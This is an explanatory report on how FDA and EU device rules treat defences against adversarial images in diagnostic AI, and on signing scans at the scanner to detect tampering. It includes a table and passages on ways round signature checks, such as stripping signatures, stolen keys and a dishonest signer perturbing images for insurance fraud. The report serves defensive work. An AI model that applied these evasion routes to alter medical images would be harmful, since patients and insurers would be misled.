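The FDA clears much diagnostic software through a 510(k), a submission showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If a change to the software could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before selling the changed version. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a series of questions. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't mention adversarial examples, but its questions apply readily to a filter.

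The manufacturer first checks whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other impact on the device. If so, it usually just documents the change. Examples include a security patch and encryption with an added passcode. A filter has a security purpose, but it alters the image that the model uses for diagnosis, so it almost certainly affects the device in other ways.

Later questions ask whether the change adds a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. If either answer is yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). Two of the guidance's examples resemble defences:

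- A manufacturer changes an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms, which alters how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises. This needs a new 510(k).
- A laboratory analyser starts to withhold results automatically when a sample has an invalid identifier. This also needs a new 510(k), although the purpose is to prevent errors.

By the same reasoning, a filter probably needs a new 510(k), and so does a detector that withholds the model's answer. The manufacturer would need one even with good test results if its risk assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect.

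Once the FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the vendor can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the vendor will develop and validate them, and their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

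A vendor could use such a plan to add a filter or adjust a detector's threshold later. A product that the FDA cleared without a plan gets no benefit until the vendor submits one for review. A plan can also cover retraining, so a filter has no clear regulatory advantage over adversarial training just because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The 2017 guidance is for manufacturers, so it doesn't settle what happens when a hospital adds its own filter. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how users can ensure that their input data suit the device. A hospital that filters scans first may be using the product outside those instructions, and the vendor's test results would no longer describe the system in use. The hospital should get the vendor's written agreement first. The draft is still not final, but finalising it is among the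 agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Device rules and the AI Act in Europe

In the European Union, notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for a change that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. Adding a filter could well be such a change. The regulation also makes anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance take on a manufacturer's duties. It is debatable whether adding a separate filter modifies the device, so a hospital should take legal advice before building one.

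The AI Act adds its own requirements, and Article 15 explicitly covers adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, minimum accuracy under attack or required test. A vendor could argue that access controls and signed images are enough. It could also present a high recovery rate against a fixed attack, since the article itself does not require testing against an adaptive one. The evidence a vendor needs will therefore depend largely on technical standards and on what notified bodies accept.

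These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed them so that the standards and support measures would be ready, according to the European Parliament's summary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, which could include a face-recognition service.

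Sources disagree about the original date in the delay for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) gives August 2026, but DLA Piper gives August 2027, which fits the one-year extension described by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. Team-NB adds that the Act's requirements will apply to medical devices directly, alongside the existing device rules. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that could still change this by making the device rules the primary framework.

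The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. If adding a defence after August 2028 counts as a significant change, it would bring an older product under the Act, which gives its vendor a reason to add the defence earlier or not at all.

### Protecting the image's path

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop attackers from altering scans instead of trying to make models withstand altered ones. A hospital makes its own scans and can control them until the model reads them, whereas a face-recognition service receives images from outsiders, so an attacker controls the input from the start.

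The main system to protect is the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores scans and sends them to doctors and software. An attacker can reach it through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or physical access to the equipment. Breaking into one scanner exposes the images from that machine, while breaking into the archive exposes every scan. Levy and colleagues recommend encrypting network traffic and updating systems regularly, and say these measures deserve more attention than adversarial detectors.

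These measures also protect against data theft and ransomware, which are documented threats. But they don't make the network as closed as the argument requires. Levy and colleagues themselves cite a report that PACS networks exposed a billion medical images in 2020. Encrypting traffic also doesn't stop an administrator from editing the stored files.

### How a signature made at the scanner works

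A digital signature reveals whether anyone has changed a file since it was signed. It involves four steps:

1. The scanner runs the finished file through a hash function, which condenses it into a short number.
2. It transforms this number with a private key that only the scanner holds, and stores the result in the file as the signature.
3. The computer that runs the model later hashes the file it received.
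4. It applies the scanner's public key to the signature and checks that the result matches the new hash.

An example with very small numbers shows how this works in RSA, a common signature system. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and both computers keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. The scanner computes $4^7 = 16{,}384$, which leaves 16, so the signature is 16. The receiving computer calculates $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves 4. This matches the hash, so the file passes. If an attacker changes a pixel and the file's new hash is 9, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits.

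Changing a single pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different hash, so the size of the perturbation doesn't matter. The attacker can know exactly how the system works, because forging a signature requires the private key. The check needs no training data, and because it leaves the pixels unchanged, it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean scans as long as genuine scans pass.

Some genuine scans will fail the signature check, because routine processing such as compression or cropping invalidates a signature just as an attack would. The software that does this processing has to check the original image's signature and sign its own output, which gives the hospital more keys to manage.

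DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a field for digital signatures, and Levy and colleagues report that some scanners can create them. They recommend that hospitals enable signatures where possible and check them before any analysis. They did not test signature checks in a working hospital, so the cost of the checks and the number of genuine scans they would block are unknown.

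Signing also fits the regulations better than a filter. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a check that only warns staff about a bad signature looks much like the encryption example, which needed no new 510(k), while a check that withholds results is more like the laboratory analyser. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists authenticity and integrity among the security objectives for devices that legally count as "cyber devices", and signatures support both.

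### What a signature does not stop

Levy and colleagues say that signatures can "provably guarantee" that nobody has tampered with an image. The guarantee covers only tampering between signing and checking, and it holds only while the private key stays secret.

| Attack | Does the signature check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Altering a scan in the archive or on the network | Yes |
| Deleting the signature | Only if the system rejects unsigned scans |
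| Substituting another patient's signed scan | Only if the signature also covers the patient's identity and the examination |
| Altering a scan inside the scanner before signing | No |
| Signing an altered scan with a stolen key | No, until the hospital cancels the key |
| Altering the image after the check, or the model's report | No |
| Signing a scan that the signer has altered | No |

If a hospital's system accepts unsigned scans from older scanners that can't sign, an attacker can strip the signature from a newer scan and make it look like it came from an older machine. The hospital could limit this risk by recording which scanners should sign, and by sending unsigned scans to a radiologist instead of the model. Scans from other hospitals are also hard to verify, because the receiving hospital needs a reliable copy of each sender's public key.

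A dishonest signer is harder to deal with. In the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, the dermatologist takes the photograph and controls the computer that sends it. If that computer holds the signing key, the dermatologist can perturb the image before signing it, and the insurer will receive a valid signature.

A camera that signs each photograph internally would make this harder, although the dermatologist could still photograph a doctored print. The insurer could also have an independent doctor re-examine a random sample of patients before surgery. That would catch false claims whether they came from an adversarial example, a swapped photograph or a lie.
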